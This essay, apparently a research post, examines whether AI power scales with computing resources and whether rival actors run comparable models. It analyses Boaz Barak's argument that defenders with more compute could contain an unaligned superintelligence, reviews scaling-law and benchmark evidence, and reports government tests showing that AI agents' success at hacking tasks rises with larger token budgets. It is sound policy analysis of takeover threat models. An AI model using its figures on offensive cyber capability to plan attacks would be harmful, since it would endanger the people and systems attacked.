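# Is AI power proportional to computing resources, and does everyone have comparable models?

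## The two assumptions and the argument that rests on them

Modern AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips. An actor's computing resources, or compute, are the arithmetic operations its chips can perform. Companies and states hold very unequal amounts of compute, and outsiders can estimate these amounts more easily than they can estimate talent or secret methods. Some writers on AI safety therefore use compute as a measure of AI power, meaning what a company, state or criminal group can achieve with all the AI it runs, relative to everyone else.

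Using compute this way requires two assumptions. The first is that AI power is proportional to compute, so an actor with ten times the chips has ten times the power. The second is that everyone runs models of about the same quality, so a chip is as useful to one owner as to another. If both hold, the balance of power is the same as the balance of compute. An actor could own most of the world's chips and still be the weaker side if either assumption fails.

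### Barak's argument

Boaz Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard and also works at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In January 2025 he published *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. The sixth thought is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, where "superintelligence" means an AI system far more capable than people. He warns readers that he states his points in their strongest form, without hedges.

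His example is North Korea. The country has an estimated 50 or more bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and probably biological and chemical weapons as well. Two hundred years ago a state with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per capita, because other states have far more of everything. Barak generalises from this, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

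1. The damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power. If there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, humanity would be doomed. In a world where many actors have one, the balance between aligned and unaligned systems matters.
2. Intelligence, to a first approximation, comes in units of compute. Barak flags this as an oversimplification.
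3. Actors spend their compute on attack, on defence, or on neutral, profit-driven work.
4. Intelligence makes a given amount of resources go further for attackers and defenders alike. It may help one side more than the other, but not infinitely more.
5. Defenders have far more compute than attackers, much as the resources that societies now spend on policing and defence dwarf those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states.

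So defenders can keep roughly today's equilibrium. Barak concludes that there is no absolute level of intelligence at which the existence of one misaligned system means doom, though he does not conclude that anyone is safe.

Barak gives further reasons to think the odds favour defence. Very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. It is also unclear whether attackers are short of intelligence. In Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and October 7, the defender often could have used more of it, and attackers with better foresight might not have attacked. Barak also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology devastates civilisation by default. As long as aligned systems dominate, he expects them to discover dangerous technologies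 first and leave time to prepare.

In the comments under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak says that by a dominating lead he means something like that of the United States over North Korea, not over Russia. Elsewhere in the thread he imagines one side using the intelligence of 50 biology experts to do as much damage as possible, and the other using that of 5,000 to foresee and prevent it. He thinks the defenders would have a good shot. Several commenters doubted this, especially for engineered pathogens.

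Premise 5 is partly a recommendation. Barak wants developers to spend a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute on safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times, and he hopes that the bodies controlling most compute will be at least somewhat responsive to the will of the people. A data centre that serves advertisements counts as neutral until somebody redirects it. By March 2026 Barak was gloomy about that part. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that society is not ready for AI and is not showing signs of getting ready. His examples included the growing biological and cyber capabilities of models, including open ones.

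Other proposals also focus on controlling compute. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) recommends keeping large amounts of compute away from rogue states and non-state actors, arguing that powerful states can deter one another but nobody can robustly deter a terrorist group. That policy helps most if groups with little compute also have little AI power.

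### The premise Barak leaves mostly implicit

Premise 2 does not establish the conclusion by itself, because more compute means more intelligence only if a unit of compute yields about as much intelligence for everyone. Suppose defenders hold 90% of all compute and attackers 10%, but the attackers have a model that gets twenty times as much useful work out of each operation. The defenders can then do 90 units of work and the attackers 200, so the attackers have the advantage despite having far less compute.

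Barak seems to assume that nothing like this will happen. He describes a world where many actors have superintelligence, which suggests that nobody is far ahead. He also expects aligned systems to find dangerous technologies first, which would be odd if they were less capable than the unaligned ones. He came closer to stating this premise in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), where he compares a large general-purpose model to a forklift, which supplies strength to whoever drives it. He argues that if an agent gets the vast majority of its intelligence from such a model, and many other agents can use the same model, then a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominating actor. He notes that a world of many competing agents might not be safer.

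Barak's argument allows for unequal models, as long as the attackers' models are not so much better that they cancel the defenders' lead in compute. If the defenders have the better models, his case gets stronger.

Some writers expect differences between models to determine who has more power. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. It says a country can fall behind on stealth or hypersonic missiles and keep the military balance, but that superintelligence is different. On that view, the quality of the best model matters most, and a rival with plenty of chips but last year's model is at a serious disadvantage.

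### How a developer makes and runs a model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train a language model, the developer's computers give it a stretch of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjust the weights to improve the prediction slightly. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text, and usually follow it with further training on instructions and tasks. The model's training compute is the number of operations all of this training takes, usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication.

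The developer trains the model once, which produces a file of weights that is easy to copy. Running the model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it requires further operations every time. An owner can run many copies of one model at the same time, with the number limited by the owner's inference compute.

Who can run a model depends on who has its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download the weights and run them, and the developer has no practical way to take them back.

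Capability is what one model can do, as measured by a stated test, and a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. Capability depends on more than compute. Developers keep finding better methods and better data that achieve the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and methods by multiplying the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods used with it. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, then 10^25 FLOP spent with the new method is equivalent to 2 × 10^25 FLOP spent with the old one. Two actors with identical chips can therefore have different amounts of effective compute.

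### What "proportional" could mean

If a model's capability were proportional to its training compute, ten times the compute would make a model ten times as capable. Barak himself does not believe this. In *The Shape of AGI* (2023), he wrote that capabilities grow with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would then bring about the same improvement as going from 10^25 to 10^26, with a tenth of the additional compute. "Proportional" is also hard to interpret here, because capability is measured by test scores and it is not obvious what it would mean for one model to be ten times as capable as another.

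An owner can increase inference compute by buying more chips to run the same model. Twice the chips run twice the copies, which do about twice the work if it can be split into independent tasks, such as checking ten thousand separate programs for security holes. Extra copies help less when the work is harder to split.

Barak's argument uses a claim about how an actor's power relates to its share of all compute. In a reply under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he assumes, to a first approximation, that there will be ways to translate compute into intelligence, and that the intelligence an entity controls is "proportional to the amount of compute it has". He puts aside whether the compute goes to training or inference, and says he means total intelligence, not individual superintelligences.

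Barak's logarithmic claim of 2023 concerns a single model, while his proportionality claim of 2025 concerns everything an actor runs, so the two are compatible. But the 2025 claim sets aside the difference between training and inference, which affects whether proportionality holds. If all sides already have the same model, extra compute mostly goes to running more copies of it, and proportionality is at least a reasonable first guess. If each side has to train its own model, some of its compute goes into improving that model, and the logarithmic relationship applies to that part.

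This also puts the two assumptions in some tension. If training compute makes models better, and actors have unequal amounts of compute, we would expect their models to be unequal too. The models would be equal only if capability spread from actors with more compute to those with less, through released weights, leaked know-how, or services that sell access to everyone.

### What "comparable models" could mean

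The strictest version of the assumption about comparable models is that all the relevant actors have equally capable models today. A weaker version is that followers reach the same capability as the leaders after a lag, which can differ between groups of followers. With a one-year lag, everyone eventually gets every model, but the followers are always a year behind. Whether this is a problem for Barak's argument depends on who the followers are. The lag gives defenders time to prepare if the followers are attackers, but it gives attackers a head start if the followers are hospitals and water companies.

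Even when the same model is on sale to everyone, some customers may get much more out of it than others. A developer may let vetted security firms use abilities that it blocks for the public, and a customer with a large budget can let the model work on a problem for hours while a poorer one gets a quick answer. A third version of the assumption is therefore that actors have equal permission and equal means to use the models that exist. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicts that the important gaps will depend less on big differences between the core models and increasingly on whose versions face safety restrictions, whose allow more compute at the time of use, and the surrounding software. Zvi Mowshowitz relays the prediction in his newsletter *AI #132 Part 2*. If Brundage is right, comparing models on public tests would understate how unequal their users are.

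Open weights let people use a model without anyone's approval, but they don't provide the resources to run it. A small group can download a large model for free and still be unable to afford to run many copies.

### An illustrative formula

A toy formula keeps the two assumptions apart. Take two actors, A and B, with power P and compute C. Let e stand for efficiency, meaning everything that makes one actor's compute worth more than another's: a better model, better methods, fewer restrictions. Then

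P_A/P_B = (e_A/e_B) × (C_A/C_B)^β

The exponent β describes how power grows with compute. Power is proportional to compute if β = 1, so that doubling an actor's compute doubles its power, and returns diminish if β is below 1. Actors A and B have comparable models if e_A = e_B. The formula is illustrative and not fitted to data, and the values of β and e below are made up.

Suppose A has ten times as much compute as B:

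| Case | β | e_A/e_B | P_A/P_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Diminishing returns to compute | 0.5 | 1 | about 3.2 |
| A is five times less efficient | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Diminishing returns, and A is five times less efficient | 0.5 | 0.2 | about 0.6 |

In the last case, the side with ten times the compute is weaker. That result depends partly on where the efficiency term goes. If e multiplies compute before the exponent applies, as in effective compute, the last row is about 1.4 and A stays slightly ahead. The other rows do not change.

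Errors in the assumptions can also lead us to underestimate the richer side's advantage. The formula treats e and C as independent, but they may not be. If A uses its extra compute to train a model twice as efficient as B's, then with β = 1, A's tenfold advantage in compute becomes a twentyfold advantage in power.

The same arithmetic shows how much Barak's conclusion depends on the assumptions. Suppose defenders need a hundred times the attackers' power, going by his figures of 5,000 experts against 50. With β = 1 and equal efficiency, they need a hundred times the attackers' compute. If they are five times less efficient, still with β = 1, they need five hundred times the attackers' compute. If efficiency is equal but β is 0.5, they need ten thousand times. Whether the more powerful side wins is a separate question. The answer depends on how attack compares with defence and on whether what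 AI safety researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption holds, which is roughly that whatever one side can do with its resources, the other side can do in proportion with its own.

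## How model capability changes with training compute

How much a model improves with ten times as much training compute depends on what we measure. Researchers first studied this by measuring how well a model predicts text, which few users would notice.

### Scaling laws

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

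Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded how the loss fell as they added parameters, text and compute. With compute well divided between model size and length of training, the loss followed

L = (C_c/C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C_c is a constant. This is a power law, which means that multiplying C by a given factor always multiplies L by the same amount, whatever the starting point. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. So equal percentage gains cost equal multiples of compute, which is close to Barak's logarithmic rule. By this formula, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

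The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that improvement must level off before the loss reaches zero, because no model can predict human writing perfectly.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text for the compute they used. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, so about 3.2 times each. They tested this against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Using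 the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and it is also cheaper to run because it is a quarter of the size.

Gopher and Chinchilla show that equal training compute does not guarantee equal capability, even without a secret invention. Chinchilla performed better because DeepMind divided the compute more effectively between model size and training data. DeepMind published the result, so the advantage did not stay private.

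### Halving the error rate

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable human text is, so no amount of compute removes it. The other two terms are the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model gets larger, and the other shrinks as the model is trained on more text.

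We can use this to work out how much compute a better model needs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. A developer that divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens will increase N in proportion to C^0.45 and D in proportion to C^0.55. Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink as C^−0.154, so halving them takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute.

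*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects this to mistakes that a user would notice. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and every token has to be right. If R is the reducible loss, the probability of getting one token right is roughly e^−R, and the probability of getting the whole answer right is roughly e^−RT. When errors are rare, the error rate is close to RT, so halving the error rate requires halving R. Going from 10% wrong answers to 5% would therefore take 90 times the compute. Reaching 2.5% would take about 8,000 times the original compute, and reaching 1% would take about 3 million times.

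These numbers are not firmly established. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for text, compared with the original 0.34 and 0.28. The DeepMind team confirmed that the results differed because its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, and cutting it tenfold takes about 400,000 times.

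The step from loss to errors is also idealised. It assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent and that one wrong token ruins the answer, but a model can sometimes correct its mistakes. The calculation also holds methods fixed, although developers keep changing them.

### Scores, capabilities and the length of tasks

Most published comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, a benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero for weak models, climbs steeply, and levels off near the top. Ten times the compute can therefore raise the score by 20 percentage points or produce no visible gain, depending on how hard the questions are.

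The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that every model m has a single capability C_m, and that every benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to the real scores, which in the original study were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models do not all need to have taken the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B link the two.

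The public index now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four results per model and sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. Its zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130.

Capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The capability scores are calculated without compute data, so the method does not build in this relationship. Ho and colleagues measured the slope within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly 10 points on the public scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the original units, so matching that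 gain through scaling alone would take about 500 times as much compute. The slope is very uncertain because each generation contributed only four models. The steepest and shallowest of the three slopes give estimates of about 190 times and over 6,000 times.

A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI adds that developers can train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

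The time horizon is a more concrete measure of capability. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Fogelson and colleagues class it as a power law in compute and describe a simple mechanism, in which a task has many steps and a single mistake spoils it. If the chance of error is 1% per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If the chance of error is 0.5%, that rises to about 138 steps. This small improvement in reliability would hardly change a benchmark score, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete.

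That doubling would take 90 times the compute if errors per step fell as slowly as errors per token in the calculation above. A second estimate is much lower, at about three times the compute. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon rises exponentially with their capability score. Combining that with the slope from the Llama models makes the horizon grow as about C^0.6, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about four times as long. I would not put much weight on either estimate, because errors per token are a poor proxy for failed steps, and the second method combines a slope from a few Llama models with a conversion fitted on quite different models. But both exponents are below 1, so neither estimate supports proportionality for a single model.

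Game-playing programs follow another power law. In Hex, Connect Four and several other games, researchers have found that a program's Elo rating, the rating used in chess, rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so this steady rise means that the program's underlying strength grows as a power of compute. A player with three times its opponent's strength wins three games out of four. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the compute triples a program's strength. Against an initially equal opponent that didn't improve, three such increases would raise its win rate from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. The gains shrink because the win rate can't exceed 100%, even though strength triples each time.

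| Measure | Relationship to training compute | Effect of ten times the compute, with the same methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | Falls as a power law | About 30% lower |
| Benchmark score | S-shaped in log compute | Large gain in the middle, little near 0% or 100% |
| ECI | About linear in log compute | Roughly 10 points more |
| Time horizon | Rises as a power law | Perhaps 4 times as long |
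| Strength at games | Rises as a power law | Multiplied by a factor that depends on the game |

How much a gap in model capability affects the balance of power depends on the task. An attacker who only needs a model to reproduce a known software flaw gains little from capability beyond what that requires. But when an attacker and a defender compete directly, a gap that barely shows up in benchmark scores may decide who wins.

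### What 809 models show

The scaling laws come from experiments in which one team varied model size, training text and compute and kept nearly everything else the same. Real developers also differ in their data, methods and skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of the difference between real models comes from compute. It uses the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and the scores are corrected for lucky guesses.

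They then fitted a regression, a formula that separates the influence of several factors:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term covers improvements that reached the whole field, so it has the same value for every model from the same period. The developer term covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

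The slope of 0.79 means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of zero, so it would score about 69% with ten times the compute and about 83% with a hundred times. A model that already scores 90% would reach only about 95% with ten times the compute. The standard error of the slope is 0.19, so the 69% could plausibly be anything from 60% to 76%.

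Training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. About 47% is particular to individual models, and developers and shared progress account for the rest. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45%. So if we know only the training compute of two models, we can make only a rough guess at which one scores higher.

At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. More exactly, they compared the best model at each end of their sample. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, and that increase alone predicts a slightly larger rise in the log-odds than the one that occurred.

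Both results can be true because the importance of compute depends on how much it varies among the models being compared. Many of the 809 models used similar amounts of compute and differ mainly in how people adjusted them after training. Compute cannot explain differences between models that used the same amount of it, but when it differs by a factor of thousands, its effect outweighs all other factors.

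Factors other than compute still have large effects. Shared progress let a model from the last third of the sample match one from the first third with 7.5 times less compute. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Microsoft was about 60 times more efficient than the small developers, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was only 2.3 times more efficient. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. These factors matter most for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and with small developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

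An actor with ten times the training compute of its rival could easily end up with the worse model, because tenfold differences in efficiency are common, but one with a thousand times the compute probably would not. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without access to rapidly growing compute.

One reason to treat the 80–90% with caution is that the slope may be lower for large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope was 0.47. At that slope, ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 61%, and the growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in log-odds.

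Companies with closed models rarely publish their training compute, so the study by Mertens and colleagues relies on outside estimates. It uses about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so even 100,000 of them running at full speed for 165 days would perform only about 1.4 × 10^27. The main result holds with a lower estimate. If we put GPT-4.5 at 10^27 FLOP and keep the slope of 0.79, compute still accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and GPT-4.5's training appears to have wasted less compute. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the most speculative estimates, and compute remained the largest factor in frontier progress.

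The efficiency estimates are weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where they would be most useful. Each company has so few models in the data that its efficiency is statistically indistinguishable from that of the small developers. One exam is also a narrow measure of capability, although a second analysis using difficult mathematics problems gave similar results. In that analysis, compute accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance.

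The biggest limitation is that the sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The researchers excluded them because they had no data on the compute those models use at run time. When they added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Nearly every leading model since the sample ended has been a reasoning model, so the 80–90% estimate applies to an earlier period.

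### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly better, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, yet it probably took less compute to train. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before.

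Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to advances in post-training. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text (pre-training), then on instructions and tasks (post-training). Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more compute productively in post-training, which led to the reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

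OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training tasks to do so, and was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

If capability rose with training compute at the average rate for Llama models, going from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would have taken roughly 28 times the compute, but OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Better training methods explain only part of this improvement, because GPT-5 also uses more compute at run time.

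This is a clear counterexample to the idea that more training compute always gives the better model, but a weaker one to the idea that a company's compute determines its capability. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If the experiments produced the better methods, GPT-5's advantage still came from compute, but from compute that is not included in scaling laws. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the training budget.

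Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The developers of the largest models often did not have the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its competitors.

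### Colossus 2

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre by power was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (listed as SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's tables). A different company had the top-scoring model. Does this mean compute matters less than the regressions suggest?

The case shows much less than that, partly because a site's owner may not be its user. Epoch AI's sources for Colossus 2 include an agreement for Anthropic to use the site from June 2026 and a partnership that lets Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, use Colossus. For xAI's older site, Colossus 1, Epoch AI lists xAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. Measuring compute by site ownership would therefore credit xAI with some compute that a direct competitor uses.

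Companies also have more than one site, and the ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site first in its November figures, with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824. A company could rank first and still have less total compute than a company with several medium-sized sites.

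Even if xAI used all of Colossus 2 itself, we could not work out how much compute went into its models from the size of the site alone. A data centre's size determines how much computation it can do per second, while training compute is the total computation used to train a model. We would also need to know how long the training ran and what share of the chips it used, because companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. According to Epoch AI, press reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

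By the estimate above, GPT-4.5's final training run took between 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days on H100s. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. A site of that size, used entirely for training and with the same efficiency, could repeat the run in about three to twelve days. Its owner could train a much larger model than GPT-4.5, or train a similar one and use the site for other work for the rest of the year.

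A developer needs months to train and test a model, so the best model at any time comes from hardware that its developer had earlier. The ranking of sites may have been different then, because the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

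## What compute buys when a model is run

Suppose actors A and B run the same model, and A has ten times the compute. In the toy formula, e_A = e_B, so A's advantage depends only on the exponent β. A can let the model work longer on each task, try each task many times, run more copies on separate tasks, or put a team of copies on one task. If there are enough separate tasks, A gets close to ten times as much done as B. On a single task, ten times the compute usually gives a much smaller gain.

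### More copies on separate tasks

On independent tasks, such as checking separate programs for security flaws, ten times the copies do ten times the work, so β = 1. The value of that work may grow more slowly. A will probably start with the programs that matter most, so checking later ones is worth less. People may have to read the reports, and buying more chips does not increase the number of readers. All copies of a model will also miss any kind of flaw that the model never notices. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much an actor gains economically by doing more tasks with the same inference compute per task, and expect the answer to vary a great deal by domain.

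### Longer work on each task

Reasoning models use tokens for their intermediate steps. An agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor, also uses tokens to read the result of each action and choose the next. Every token takes compute, so a limit on tokens effectively limits inference compute.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how larger token budgets affect models' success in hacking exercises. Models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

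AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of percentage points, that model would solve about 12% with 5 million. Suppose B uses 5 million tokens on each of 100 tasks and solves 12. If A uses 50 million on each of the same tasks, it solves 30, or two and a half times as many for ten times the compute. If A can find 1,000 similar tasks, it can use the same total compute at 5 million tokens per task and solve about 120.

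Irregular's "cost per success" is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, and it helps an owner decide when to stop a run. It starts high, because very short runs rarely finish anything, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve. An owner with plenty of tasks should stop each run near the lowest point and start on another task. Longer runs make sense only when worthwhile tasks run out, or when one task matters far more than the rest.

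Extra inference compute is unusually helpful for hacking. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial control system, and their performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute without levelling off. AISI later tested other fields in *More compute, more capability*. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code or trying the exploit.

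The gains look larger if we measure the length of task a model can finish. AISI estimated that the best current models' time horizon for cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Using twenty times the tokens thus increased the length about seven times, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. Under that power law, ten times the tokens would give about 4.5 times the length.

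One reason is that long tasks take more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that the number of tokens needed grew with the time a skilled person would take. No model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A poor actor with the best model may therefore be unable to finish a long task, even though it does about as well as a rich one on short tasks.

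It is not clear how far this extends beyond hacking. AISI notes that results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, suggest the gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks. Fogelson and colleagues cite the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who found sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's time-horizon measure. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks, reports that longer runs stop helping after a point.

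More reasoning can even lower accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters answered 60 competition mathematics problems with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models are small by current standards. An owner who knows where the peak is can stop there, so reasoning past it wastes compute but doesn't give an advantage to those with less compute.

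### Effort settings

Customers of closed models usually control inference compute through an effort setting, which determines roughly how much the model reasons and acts before it finishes. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models at different settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at the lowest setting and 58 at the highest.

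That is a large difference compared with the gaps between companies. Google DeepMind reports index scores of 59 for its own Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two customers using the same model at different settings can have a much larger gap in performance than two using rival models at full effort.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Opus 5 on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of professional work. The model scored 407 Elo points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, and used about eight times as many output tokens. With a gap that large, the high-effort version should win about 91% of direct comparisons.

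Most of the gain comes before the top setting. On another benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 1606 Elo points at "high", 1693 at "xhigh" and 1720 at "max". The last step adds only 27 points, which means the top setting wins about 54% of comparisons with the one below it. A customer therefore loses little by going without the top setting, but loses a lot if they can afford only the lowest.

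### Many attempts at one task

Instead of one long attempt, A can make many separate ones. If each has probability p of success and they are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 99.4%. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, a hundred attempts give only a 1% chance.

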